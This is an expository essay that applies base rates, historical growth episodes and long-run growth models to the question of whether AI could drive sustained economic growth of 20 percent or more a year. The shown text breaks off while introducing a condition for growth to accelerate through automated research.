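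### Which limits depend on scarce human labour

The same investment arithmetic applies whether people or machines do the work. More productive capital would relax this limit. If capital were worth only 1.5 years of output, replacing what wears out and growing the stock by 20 percent a year would take 37.5 percent of output instead of 75. Faster wear or obsolescence would raise that share again.

Countries at the frontier also have no one to copy, and they can't repeat the one-time gain in output from moving workers from farms to factories. Both limits would remain even if labour became plentiful.

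Falling returns to capital are different, because they arise when machines outnumber the people available to use them. A building firm with one driver gains little from a second excavator. If excavators could drive themselves, the firm could expand by buying more, and returns would fall much more slowly or perhaps not at all, though land, energy or raw materials could still become scarce.

Slow workforce growth limits output growth only while production needs people, which is why forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that AI can substitute for human labour. The weights in the growth formula also depend on this need, because labour receives about 60 percent of income only while people do work that machines cannot. If machines could do nearly all of that work, capital's weight could rise well above 0.4, and 20 percent capital growth would add more than 8 percentage points to output growth.

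More or faster researchers, human or machine, could find new ideas sooner. But a trial of a drug's long-term effects still takes years, and so does rebuilding a power grid. Laws and customers' habits can also delay adoption even when the technology is ready. The East Asian record is little guide to how far those delays could shrink, because those countries were mostly adopting technologies that others had already tested.

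## Count the episodes and compute a base rate

Forecasters can compute a base rate for all economies directly from the few sustained episodes above 20 percent. Developed economies have had no such episodes, so any estimate above zero for them depends on assumptions. The counts at the 10 percent threshold are a useful starting point because they include more cases.

### Episodes above 10 percent

Werker wrote for the government of Liberia, which wanted to know how other countries had reached double-digit growth. Werker searched World Bank data for 1960 to 2010 for eight-year periods in which real GDP grew by an average of at least 10 percent a year, which compounds to at least 114 percent over the period, and merged periods that overlapped or were less than two years apart into one episode. This gave 33 episodes, lasting from 8 years in Hong Kong to 33 years in China, and no country had more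 than one.

As with a five-year average, one short burst can be enough to qualify. Episodes can also seem to start before growth speeds up, because the first qualifying period may include several years of ordinary growth. Equatorial Guinea's episode, for example, begins in 1989, before its oil boom.

Most episodes had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 33. Angola, for example, was both recovering from a civil war and expanding its oil exports.

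| Cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Natural resource exports | 17 |
| Economic reforms | 13 |
| Foreign aid or remittances | 9 |
| Recovery from conflict | 9 |
| Public spending on infrastructure, education or health | 5 |

Only 4 of the 17 resource exporters also carried out serious reforms: Botswana, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea, Ireland and Chile, all well-known successes, are not on the list because they never averaged 10 percent growth for eight years in Werker's data. Ireland still became one of Europe's richest countries.

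Werker used the same method to find 148 episodes of growth between 6 and 7 percent, more than four times as many, and compared the two groups.

| Average during the episode, % of GDP | Growth of 10% or more | Growth of 6–7% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resource rents (income above the cost of extraction) | 24.4 | 7.5 |
| Industry, including mining and oil | 36.5 | 25.5 |
| Manufacturing | 10.8 | 11.4 |
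| Foreign direct investment | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Public spending on education | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The faster group had much more industry but no more manufacturing, so the difference came mainly from mines and oilfields. It also tended to have weaker property rights and business regulation, although few countries had data on these. The comparison doesn't show what caused the faster growth. Botswana is in both groups, with overlapping dates, because some of its eight-year periods averaged over 10 percent and others 6 to 7.

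About half of the episodes at 10 percent involved natural resources. At 20 percent, all the clear cases do.

Werker's forecast for Liberia did not come true. Werker judged double-digit growth likely if several iron mines opened, explorers found oil and aid continued. Liberia did not become an oil producer, and in 2014 it suffered an Ebola epidemic and a fall in iron ore prices. Its economy grew by about 2 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, according to IMF figures, compared with the 6 to 7 percent the IMF was forecasting when Werker wrote.

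### How quickly fast growth fades

Pritchett and Summers measured how well a country's growth in GDP per person in one decade predicts its growth in the next, using data from up to 142 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that past growth predicted later growth perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help. The regression coefficient is the share of a country's lead over average growth that it can expect to keep in the next decade.

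| Decades compared | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Past growth explained only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the following decade. With two decades in between, it explained almost nothing.

If m is average growth, g is a country's recent growth and b is the coefficient, the forecast for the next decade is

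m + b × (g − m).

With average growth of 2 percent and a coefficient of 0.3, the forecast for a country that has been growing by 10 percent a year is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 percent a year in the next decade and 2.7 percent in the one after. For a country that has been growing by 20 percent, the forecast is 7.4 percent and then 3.6 percent. Assuming that recent growth will continue is the same as using a coefficient of 1.

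Above-average growth persists more than below-average growth. When Pritchett and Summers estimated the two separately, the coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for the rest. At 0.44, growth of 20 percent would fall to about 10 percent in the next decade. But this extrapolates well beyond their data. They excluded Equatorial Guinea as an extreme outlier, and the fastest episode they list is 9.8 percent a year per person.

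Simple extrapolation works well for countries that grow at close to the average rate. Extending Denmark's growth rate around 1900 for almost a century predicts its 2010 income to within about 1 percent. Pritchett, Sen and colleagues suggest that leading economies can sustain growth of at most about 2 percent a year, while growth in developing countries varies much more from decade to decade. This is a good reason to count the two groups separately.

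Pritchett and Summers also looked at 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. An episode had to last at least eight years under their dating method, and the median length was only nine. Of the 21 episodes that had ended by 2010, 19 were followed by slower growth. The median growth rate in the next episode was 2.1 percent a year, about the world average. Brazil's slowdown was especially severe. Its income per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then barely changed for 22 years.

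Seven of the 28 episodes were still under way when the data ended in 2010, so later growth is a small test of the result. The last column below is the IMF's figure for total growth minus approximate population growth.

| Country | Growth per person in the episode | Growth per person, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | 9.8% | about −2% |
| Angola | 9.2% | about −2% |
| China | 8.6% | about 6% |
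| Laos | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Cambodia | 6.4% | about 5% |
| India | 6.3% | about 5% |
| Sierra Leone | 6.1% | about 1% |

All seven slowed, as Pritchett and Summers would have predicted, although the pandemic accounts for part of this. Median growth afterward was about 3 percent, somewhat higher than the 2.1 percent after earlier episodes. The four Asian economies kept much more of their growth than the three resource exporters, so the cause of a boom probably helps predict how long it will last.

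Their forecasts for China and India have held up fairly well. These forecasts also allowed for each country's income, since poorer countries had recently been growing faster.

| Growth per person | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Forecast for 2013–2023 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Actual, 2013–2023 | about 5.7% | about 5% |

Both countries grew faster than forecast, but the forecast was more accurate than an extrapolation of their earlier growth, particularly for China. If China's official figures are too high, the forecast for China was even more accurate.

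Pritchett and Summers also criticised the IMF for assuming that fast growth would last. Its 2013 forecasts for 185 countries implied a coefficient of 0.48, compared with 0.26 in the historical data. Yet the IMF was nearly right about China, forecasting growth of 6.5 percent a year per person from 2014 to 2018, when the actual rate was about 6.4 percent. Regression to the mean is a good starting point, but knowledge of a particular country can improve on it.

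### How often growth exceeds 20 percent

Two partial counts show how rare growth of 20 percent is. The first uses an older edition of the World Bank's growth series, in a copy posted by the GitHub user bumbeishvili. It covers the 64 economies with data between 1961 and 2017 that fall between Aruba and France, inclusive, in order of country code. The second uses the IMF's April 2025 figures for about 195 economies from 2013 to 2024. Neither count includes regional totals.

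Economies later in the alphabet are missing before 2013, including Kuwait, Liberia, Libya, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea, which alone had seven years above 20 percent. The true worldwide share may be somewhat higher than the table shows. Income and population are from when the growth began. Assigning some causes required judgment.

| | 64 economies, 1961–2017 | About 195 economies, 2013–2024 |
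|---|---|---|
| Country-years with data | about 2,870 | about 2,340 |
| Country-years of 20% or more | 25 | 15 |
| Share of country-years | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Runs of at least two years | 4 | 1 |
| Runs of at least three years | 3 | 1 |
| Runs of at least five years | 0 | 1 |
| **Country-years of 20% or more, by population** | | |
| Under 2 million | 12 | 10 |
| 2 million or more | 13 | 5 |
| **By income** | | |
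| Already high-income | 6 | 4 |
| Poor or middle-income | 19 | 11 |
| **By main cause** | | |
| Resource boom or one large new project | 14 | 5 |
| Recovery | 9 | 8 |
| Assets moved on paper | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |

Guyana had the only five-year run of growth above 20 percent a year, from 2020 to 2024. The three-year runs in the older data are Botswana from 1971 to 1973, Bosnia from 1995 to 1997 and Azerbaijan from 2005 to 2007. The United Arab Emirates had a two-year run in 1979 and 1980.

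No country with more than 30 million people appears in either count. China came close in 1970, with 19.3 percent, mostly from recovery.

In the older data, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Botswana each averaged more than 20 percent growth a year over five years, but none exceeded 20 percent in every one of those years. Bosnia's growth was a rebound, and Azerbaijan's average falls below 20 percent when measured from its previous peak.

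Botswana, described earlier as "close to 20 percent", grew by an average of 21.1 percent a year from 1969 to 1973. It was not recovering from an earlier fall, so it meets the working definition in this edition of the data. Without 1972, however, the average drops to 19.8 percent, so it is best to treat Botswana as borderline and report the count with and without it.

None of the ten country-years in high-income economies belonged to a sustained episode. The United Arab Emirates came closest, with average growth of 15.8 percent from 1976 to 1980. If the threshold were 15 percent, it and Qatar would both be counterexamples.

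In the older data, the number of cases falls by at least half with each five-point increase in the threshold. There are 51 country-years with growth of at least 15 percent, 25 with at least 20 percent, 11 with at least 25 percent and 4 with at least 30 percent.

These counts also give a rough base rate for all economies. If the rest of the world's records are about as long as those of the 64 economies, the World Bank data up to 2025 contain around 10,500 country-years, or 2,100 separate five-year blocks. Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Libya and Oman account for four sustained episodes, and Botswana would be a fifth. The chance that a given economy starts such an episode in a given five-year block is therefore about 0.2 percent, or one in 400 to 500. Nearly all of that chance comes from small countries with a newly developed natural resource.

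### Estimating a rate from zero events

Suppose there are 35 developed economies with 65 years of data each. That gives 35 × 13 = 455 separate five-year blocks, none of which contains a sustained episode above 20 percent. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, because a rare event could easily fail to occur in 455 trials.

One approach is to find the highest rate that would not make this record very surprising. If each block independently has a chance p of an episode, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^455. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 0.7 percent. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of blocks.

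An upper bound is not a best estimate. For that, a forecaster needs a prior, which is a view of how likely the different possible rates were before seeing the data. Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. After k events in n trials, it estimates the rate as

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which here is 1/457, or about 0.2 percent. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. Its estimate is (k + ½) / (n + 1), or about 0.1 percent.

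These small differences matter more across many countries. Over the next decade, 35 economies will go through 70 five-year blocks. If each block has an independent chance p of an episode, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^70.

| Method | Chance per block | Chance of at least one episode in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.11% | 7% |
| Laplace's rule | 0.22% | 14% |
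| 95% upper bound | 0.66% | 37% |

Averaging over the uncertainty about p, instead of using a single value, lowers the estimate from Laplace's rule to 13 percent and barely changes the estimate from the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior matters far more, since one prior gives twice the estimate of the other from the same data.

Neither prior sensibly describes what people knew about economic growth before looking at these 455 blocks. With no data, both give a 50 percent chance that a country will sustain growth above 20 percent in its next five-year block, which no economist would have believed in 1961. The 0.2 percent estimate from Laplace's rule also happens to match the observed rate for the whole world, where oil and diamond booms produced all the cases. That estimate seems high for developed economies with no such boom ahead.

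A forecaster could add evidence by including more countries. No economy, rich or poor, appears to have sustained growth above 20 percent without a resource boom or a recovery. With zero events in about 2,100 blocks, Laplace's rule gives about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the 35 developed economies will do so over a decade. But most of the added countries are poor, and it is debatable how relevant their record is to rich ones.

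Using fewer countries has the opposite effect. The United States alone provides 13 blocks since 1961. Applied to those blocks, Laplace's rule gives the country a 12.5 percent chance of an episode in the next decade, compared with 0.4 percent when applied to the record of all 35 economies. The higher figure comes mostly from the prior, because 13 observations are too few to outweigh it, so it doesn't mean that the United States is more likely than the others to have an episode.

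The count of 455 blocks is also somewhat too high, because South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were poor in the 1960s and their early years don't belong in a count of developed economies. With an average of 25 developed economies instead of 35, there would be 325 blocks and the upper bound would rise to 0.9 percent.

Another approach is to estimate the chance of an extreme year from the size of ordinary ones, which requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Growth rates have "fat tails", meaning that extreme years are more common than a normal distribution (the bell curve) predicts. *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates* found that growth in 195 countries roughly follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. (This is a different idea from Laplace's rule.) *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions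 Look Like?* found the same shape for the United States over time.

Suppose US growth averages 3 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Growth of 20 percent is then 6.8 standard deviations above average. A normal distribution predicts such a year about once in 200 billion years, and a Laplace distribution about once in 30,000. The two curves look fairly similar across the range of growth observed so far. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out that a study of growth within countries had at most 61 yearly observations per country, too few to establish the shape of the tails. Both calculations are also for a single year, not five, and are valid only if growth keeps varying as it did in the past.

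*Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations* found, in data on 152 countries from 1950 to 1992, that growth varies less in larger economies, with the spread proportional to GDP raised to the power of about −0.15. The US economy is about 6,000 times as large as Guyana's was before its oil boom, so by this rule its growth should vary about a quarter as much. A base rate that pools small and large economies therefore overstates the chance of an extreme year in a large one.

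### Countries are not independent trials

The calculations treat the 35 economies as independent, but they trade with each other, borrow in the same financial markets and use much the same technology. The oil shock of 1973, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 hit most of them at once. Electric power and computers each spread through the rich world within a few decades.

If no technology available in the 1990s could produce growth of 20 percent a year, then the absence of such growth in Belgium, Denmark and Austria is close to a single observation. Adding a second decade is more informative than adding a second country, because the available technology changes between decades.

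Statisticians sometimes adjust for this kind of overlap by calculating an effective number of trials. For n blocks spread over groups of m countries, a standard approximation is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between countries within the same period. A ρ of 0 means that the countries are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that an episode happens either in all of them or in none. Here n is 455 and m is 35.

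| Correlation between countries (ρ) | Effective number of blocks | 95% upper bound per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 455 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 13 | 20.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the upper bound more than four times as high. Nobody can measure the right correlation directly, because no sustained episode has happened in a developed economy. The correlation of ordinary growth rates is only a rough substitute, since a shared recession and a shared technological boom are different events.

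Correlation between economies also changes the forecast for any particular country. If the 35 economies are independent, Laplace's rule gives a 14 percent chance that at least one has an episode in the next decade, but only a 0.4 percent chance for any particular one, such as the United States. If they all move together, there are only 13 trials, and the chance is 12.5 percent both for at least one episode and for an episode in the United States. Under the Jeffreys prior, both would be about 7 percent.

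When countries are closely linked, adding years to the record helps more than adding countries. Starting in 1870 would raise the number of five-year blocks from 13 to 31, and even then no developed economy appears to have had an episode when growth is measured from the previous peak. If the correlation between countries were 1, the longer record would lower the upper bound from 20.6 to about 9 percent per block, while adding more rich countries wouldn't lower it.

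## Decide whether national history is the right comparison for AI

A forecaster in 1750 who relied on past growth rates would have ruled out world growth of 3 percent a year, which was about the average in the twentieth century. Counting past cases carefully does not help if they are the wrong cases. Besides national economies since 1950, forecasters have compared AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, the world economy over thousands of years, and single industries that grew very fast within slow-growing economies.

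### National growth since 1950

Based on the national record, sustained growth of 20 percent a year in a large, rich economy is very unlikely, since no such economy has achieved it. National data are also the best available, and they already reflect planning laws, construction delays and other obstacles that an AI boom would face.

Experts' long-run forecasts stay close to this record. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the experts were shown growth data only for the twentieth century, and the survey did not mention AI, so their answers are mostly forecasts of growth if nothing fundamental changes.

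Production has depended on human workers in every country and every year since 1950, so adding more countries to the count cannot show what would happen if production no longer depended on them.

### Earlier general-purpose technologies

Some inventions raise output only once. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it was spreading but not once the market was saturated. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has longer-lasting effects because many industries adopt it and it leads to further inventions. If AI is a general-purpose technology, US growth per person should stay near 2 percent a year, as it did with earlier ones.

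These technologies are a good comparison because they also replaced human labour. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. The 2 percent record therefore comes from an economy that was already automating. New technology does not guarantee even that rate. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6 percent a year since then, even as smartphones spread.

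But there are very few such technologies. If electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet count as four trials with no acceleration in growth, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a one-in-six chance of causing an acceleration. The estimate also depends on the starting date, because a list that goes back to the eighteenth century would include steam power, which spread during the Industrial Revolution, when growth did speed up.

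AI may also be more general than anything on the list. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection to Charles Jones. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then. The earlier technologies each took over a few tasks. Electric motors turned lathes, for example, but people still designed the lathes. Such technologies would be a poor guide to AI's effects if AI came to do nearly everything people do at work, but they would remain a good guide if it left some essential tasks to people.

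### World output over thousands of years

Growth has sped up over the very long run. Benjamin Jones argues in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, that if incomes had always grown by 2 percent a year, people in 1670 would have had about a fiftieth of the income of people in 1870, too little to survive on. Researchers disagree about whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps.

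In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes long-term growth over the past two million years as a series of jumps between three "modes", each with its own constant growth rate.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

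Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That forecast is based on two economic transitions, plus an earlier one that Hanson takes from the growth of animal brains. It also depends on the choice of model. A simpler version, a sum of four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. Its forecasts for the next doubling time range from 18 days to four years.

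Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler one forecast that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version Hanson prefers forecast 22-fold. The preferred version, in which industry only starts to dominate in 2020, also implies world growth of 5 to 6 percent around that date, well above the actual rate of about 3 percent before the pandemic.

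David Roodman, in a post for Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, instead fitted one smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. In its basic form, the growth rate g depends on total output Y:

g = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant. As the economy expands, its growth rate stays the same if B is zero and rises if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the growth rate about 1.5 times as high.

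Any curve of this kind with B above zero reaches infinity on a definite date. The time left is

1 / (B × g).

The fitted model put growth in 2020 at about 7 percent. At that rate, the formula gives 26 years, close to the median date of 2047 from Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks. At the actual rate of about 3 percent, the formula gives 61 years.

Roodman's equation predicts infinite output at a particular date. Because that is impossible, Roodman takes this as a sign that the equation stops working sometime before then. For example, it assumes that new ideas spread instantly. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse.

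Such extrapolations have failed badly before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and forecast, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, its growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### The slowdown since about 1960

For most of recorded history, the world economy took less and less time to double. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the end of that trend to about 1960. The break is fairly mild in the world data, where output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what Roodman's model would have forecast from earlier data. The richest countries fit the model worse, since their growth has been roughly steady for over a century. When Roodman fitted the model to French output per person, every figure after 1870 was below the median forecast.

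The curve can also err by predicting too little growth. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break with the past than a continuation of it.

Davidson built a version of the model that starts from recent growth rates. In that version, the median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2082 instead of 2043. The 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870, which leaves the timing almost completely open.

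Davidson attributes the slowdown to people no longer having more children as they grew richer. Before about 1880, more output fed more people, who came up with more ideas for raising output. Once birth rates fell, extra output made people richer but no longer increased the population, so growth stopped accelerating.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this mechanism by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population when they were first cut off. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming, which could explain part of the match.

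### How little the early data show

Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early world output are largely estimates of population. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) traces many of these population estimates to an atlas published in 1978, whose figures for years before 1500 are mostly guesses. The atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, although its earliest evidence is a count of houses in 1783. Its compilers preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they expected. Angus Maddison changed only 23 percent of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 in his widely used data set.

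In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) compared several of these data sets with archaeological evidence. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that a single jump fits the data at least as well as steady acceleration. In reply, Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, but points out that this does not make another episode unlikely. Hanson models growth entirely as a series of episodes, and the resulting forecasts are even more extreme than Roodman's.

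Better early data might not change the forecasts much, because growth was clearly slower in the distant past whatever the exact numbers. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model without the oldest figures, it still gave a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if the data began in 1300, but not if they began in 1600. The long record is good evidence that growth rates can change by a large factor, but it is of little help in predicting when that might happen again.

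### Davidson's argument and Benjamin Jones's review

Davidson uses this history mainly to answer the objection that 30 percent growth is too far outside past experience to take seriously. Because growth has already risen about tenfold twice, Davidson concludes that a forecaster should not dismiss explosive growth merely because it has never happened.

Davidson's 2021 report puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. This combines a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a chance of over one-third that it then produces such growth. In an appendix, Davidson gives a personal estimate of about 30 percent for explosive growth. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so the report's chance of sufficiently capable AI arriving in time now looks low.

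Benjamin Jones thinks 30 percent growth very unlikely and objects to comparing growth rates as ratios, because the ratio depends so much on the starting rate. A rise to 3 percent is tenfold from 0.3 percent, a hundredfold from 0.03 percent, and infinite from zero. Jones would say only that growth has once risen by about 3 percentage points. Davidson partly accepts the objection and puts less weight on the tenfold comparison, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out growth of 3 percent.

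Jones also asks what such growth would mean in practice. Americans today have about 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starvation. Growth of 30 percent a year would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years, which Jones rounds to 1,000. Davidson answers that some people already spend over $1 million a year, about 100 times average world output per person, so a 100-fold increase would not require unfamiliar goods. But rich people spend much of their money on scarce property and other people's time, and not everyone could have a household staff unless machines did the work.

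This objection matters less for the event defined here, because growth of 20 percent a year for five years multiplies output by only 2.5. Over 25 years, the same growth rate would multiply output by 95. A forecaster could reasonably think five years of such growth possible and 25 years absurd.

The costs of switching to new technology would matter even within five years. Companies would have to scrap equipment early, and Jones expects its owners, along with workers whose skills lose their value, to try to block the change. Davidson suggests that AI could first expand services that need little new infrastructure, such as medical advice, law and teaching. Growth might therefore start quickly, but expanding construction, transport or manufacturing at the same pace would require physical equipment.

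### Fast industries and regions inside slow economies

Parts of an economy often grow by more than 20 percent a year. Manufacturing did so in Japan after World War II and in South Korea in the late 1960s. Shenzhen's economy grew by an average of 20.7 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, according to official Chinese figures. The city's population rose from about 300,000 to more than 13 million over those years, so roughly half of this growth came from people moving in.

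Hanson observes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy starts to limit them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total growth rises to match it. If AI follows the usual pattern, the AI industry could grow very fast for years while national growth barely changes.

Suppose one sector grows by 41 percent a year, doubling every two years, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. When the sector makes up a tenth of the economy, total growth is about 6 percent. Total growth reaches 20 percent only when the sector's share reaches 46 percent. If the sector starts at 1 percent of the economy, it needs about seven years to reach a tenth and another six to reach 46 percent.

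The calculation assumes that the sector's prices stay steady, but they often fall sharply. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming has become so productive that food is cheap, and farming's share of output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent. Computing has also become cheaper, with computing power per dollar growing by over 30 percent a year. As such goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on things that remain hard to produce, such as medical care and travel, and those determine how fast the whole economy grows.

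Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive functions. AI can do far more now, but the argument about prices depends instead on whether anything important remains that AI cannot speed up.

A fast-growing sector can still be an early sign of wider change. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution visibly affected total output. The economist William Nordhaus looked for similar signs in US data up to 2014, using seven tests of whether information technology was leading to explosive growth. Five gave evidence against it, and the other two suggested it might arrive around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but the data end before the recent boom in AI.

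### What a country can import and the world cannot

The fastest national cases may overstate how fast a frontier economy could grow, because those countries relied on foreign equipment, workers and customers. The world as a whole has to supply these itself.

Ideas cross borders even more easily. Davidson quotes Charles Jones's remark that ideas invented by Belgians are not the main reason the Belgian economy grows. A small country can therefore grow quickly without discovering anything, and a large country's extra researchers don't necessarily make it grow faster. Comparing countries shows how fast technology can spread rather than how fast the world could invent new technology.

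The United States falls between Guyana and the world as a whole in how much it can draw from outside its economy. It can import chips and attract engineers, but it already produces about a quarter of world output, so it can draw less from abroad relative to its size than Guyana can.

National growth of 20 percent and world growth of 30 percent are very different forecasts. If the United States grew by 20 percent a year and everyone else by 2 percent, world growth would be about 6.5 percent. After ten years at those rates, the United States would produce about 63 percent of world output, and world growth would still be only about 13 percent. But explosive growth could begin in one country that removed the obstacles to it, even if most others kept them.

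The national record may also understate what AI could do, because none of the fast-growing countries had a technology that could replace human labour in general. Guyana's vessels need few workers but can only produce oil. East Asian factories needed someone to run each new machine. If an economy could build machines that did most kinds of work, it could add labour as quickly as it could build and power them, without waiting for immigrants to arrive or children to grow up.

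### Test whether the old mechanism still operates

Before using a past growth rate, a forecaster should ask what produced it and whether that mechanism would still operate in the case being forecast. Davidson judges growth models this way, and the same test works for reference classes.

| Past record | What produced it | Would it operate in an AI boom in a large, rich economy? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil booms | One new export, with foreign equipment and foreign buyers | No, because the economy is too large |
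| Rebounds | Restarting production that had stopped | Only after a collapse |
| East Asian catch-up | Copying, heavy investment and workers leaving farms | Only the investment |
| Frontier growth near 2 percent | New ideas from human researchers, with machines taking over some tasks | Yes, while essential work still needs people |
| Fast industries in slow economies | Rapid progress in a few products | Yes, while other products improve slowly |
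| Accelerating world output before about 1880 | More output supported more people, who had more ideas | Not at present, but a similar process could start if output could buy AI workers |

By this test, frontier growth is the right starting point for forecasting the next few years, and any later period in which essential work still needs people. If AI could do nearly all of that work, the frontier's steady growth of about 2 percent a year would be much weaker evidence, and the acceleration of the world economy before 1880 would become more relevant.

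Even then, the older record would be a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed. After a larger harvest, people needed about 15 or 20 years to raise another adult worker, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on. The speed of growth would depend on how quickly people and machines could build computers, power plants and robots, and the record before 1880 doesn't measure that.

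## Work out what AI would have to change

If AI could do everything people do at work, including physical work, companies could build workers the way they build machines. That would loosen two of the limits that have kept rich economies far below 20 percent growth: falling returns to capital and the slow pace of human research. The workers would still cost money to build, and power stations and factories would still take time to build.

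### Labour that companies can build

With a fixed workforce, a 20 percent larger capital stock raises output by only about 8 percent. If companies add AI workers as fast as they add machines, capital and labour both grow by 20 percent, and so does output. The next 20 percent is no harder, since each machine has as many workers as before.

Growth then depends on how quickly the combined stock of machines and AI workers can reproduce itself:

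g = s / T − d

This is the earlier investment formula rearranged, where s is the investment share, d is the depreciation rate and T is the ratio of capital to output, with AI workers now counted as capital. T can be read as a reproduction time, the number of years the capital stock would take to produce its own value if all output were invested. If T is three years and 10 percent of the stock wears out annually, growing 20 percent a year requires investing 90 percent of output. If T is one year, it requires investing 30 percent, which is well within what countries have managed.

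Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used the price of computing to estimate what such growth would require. They divided a rough figure for the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second, by the operations per second that a dollar of computer chips provided at the time. This put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. In their model, where labour has a weight of 0.7, growth reaches 30 percent a year if the economy invests about 20 percent of its output, a normal share for a rich country. This result doesn't require any improvement in technology.

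The $15,000 looks more like a yearly cost than a purchase price. In their example, a chip and three years of electricity cost $60,000 and do the work of 1.6 people, or about $37,500 per worker for the three years. Their equation treats an AI worker as a one-off purchase, so $37,500 seems to fit it better. The table uses their formula to show what 20 percent growth would take at three costs. The highest cost is based on an estimate of the brain's computation that is ten times as large.

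| Cost of one AI worker | Reproduction time | Investment share if nothing wears out | Investment share if 30% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 8 months | 13% | 33% |
| $37,500 | 15 months | 25% | 63% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 years | 67% | Impossible |

Chips last only a few years, while buildings and roads last for decades, so the right figure lies somewhere between the last two columns. The cost could be much lower than any of these figures. The estimate covers each AI worker computing around the clock all year, but a full-time employee works less than a quarter of those hours. Erdil and Besiroglu also expected hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years.

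Nobody knows how much computation an AI needs to replace a person, and the brain is only a rough guide. The formula also leaves out the effect of demand on prices. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, the world's computing hardware could have run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, fewer than the American labour force. A rush to build billions more would push up the price of chips until manufacturers could expand.

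### Research done by machines

Growth in this model is fast but steady. It accelerates only if productivity rises as well, which is where automated research comes in. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for acceleration:

r + β > 1

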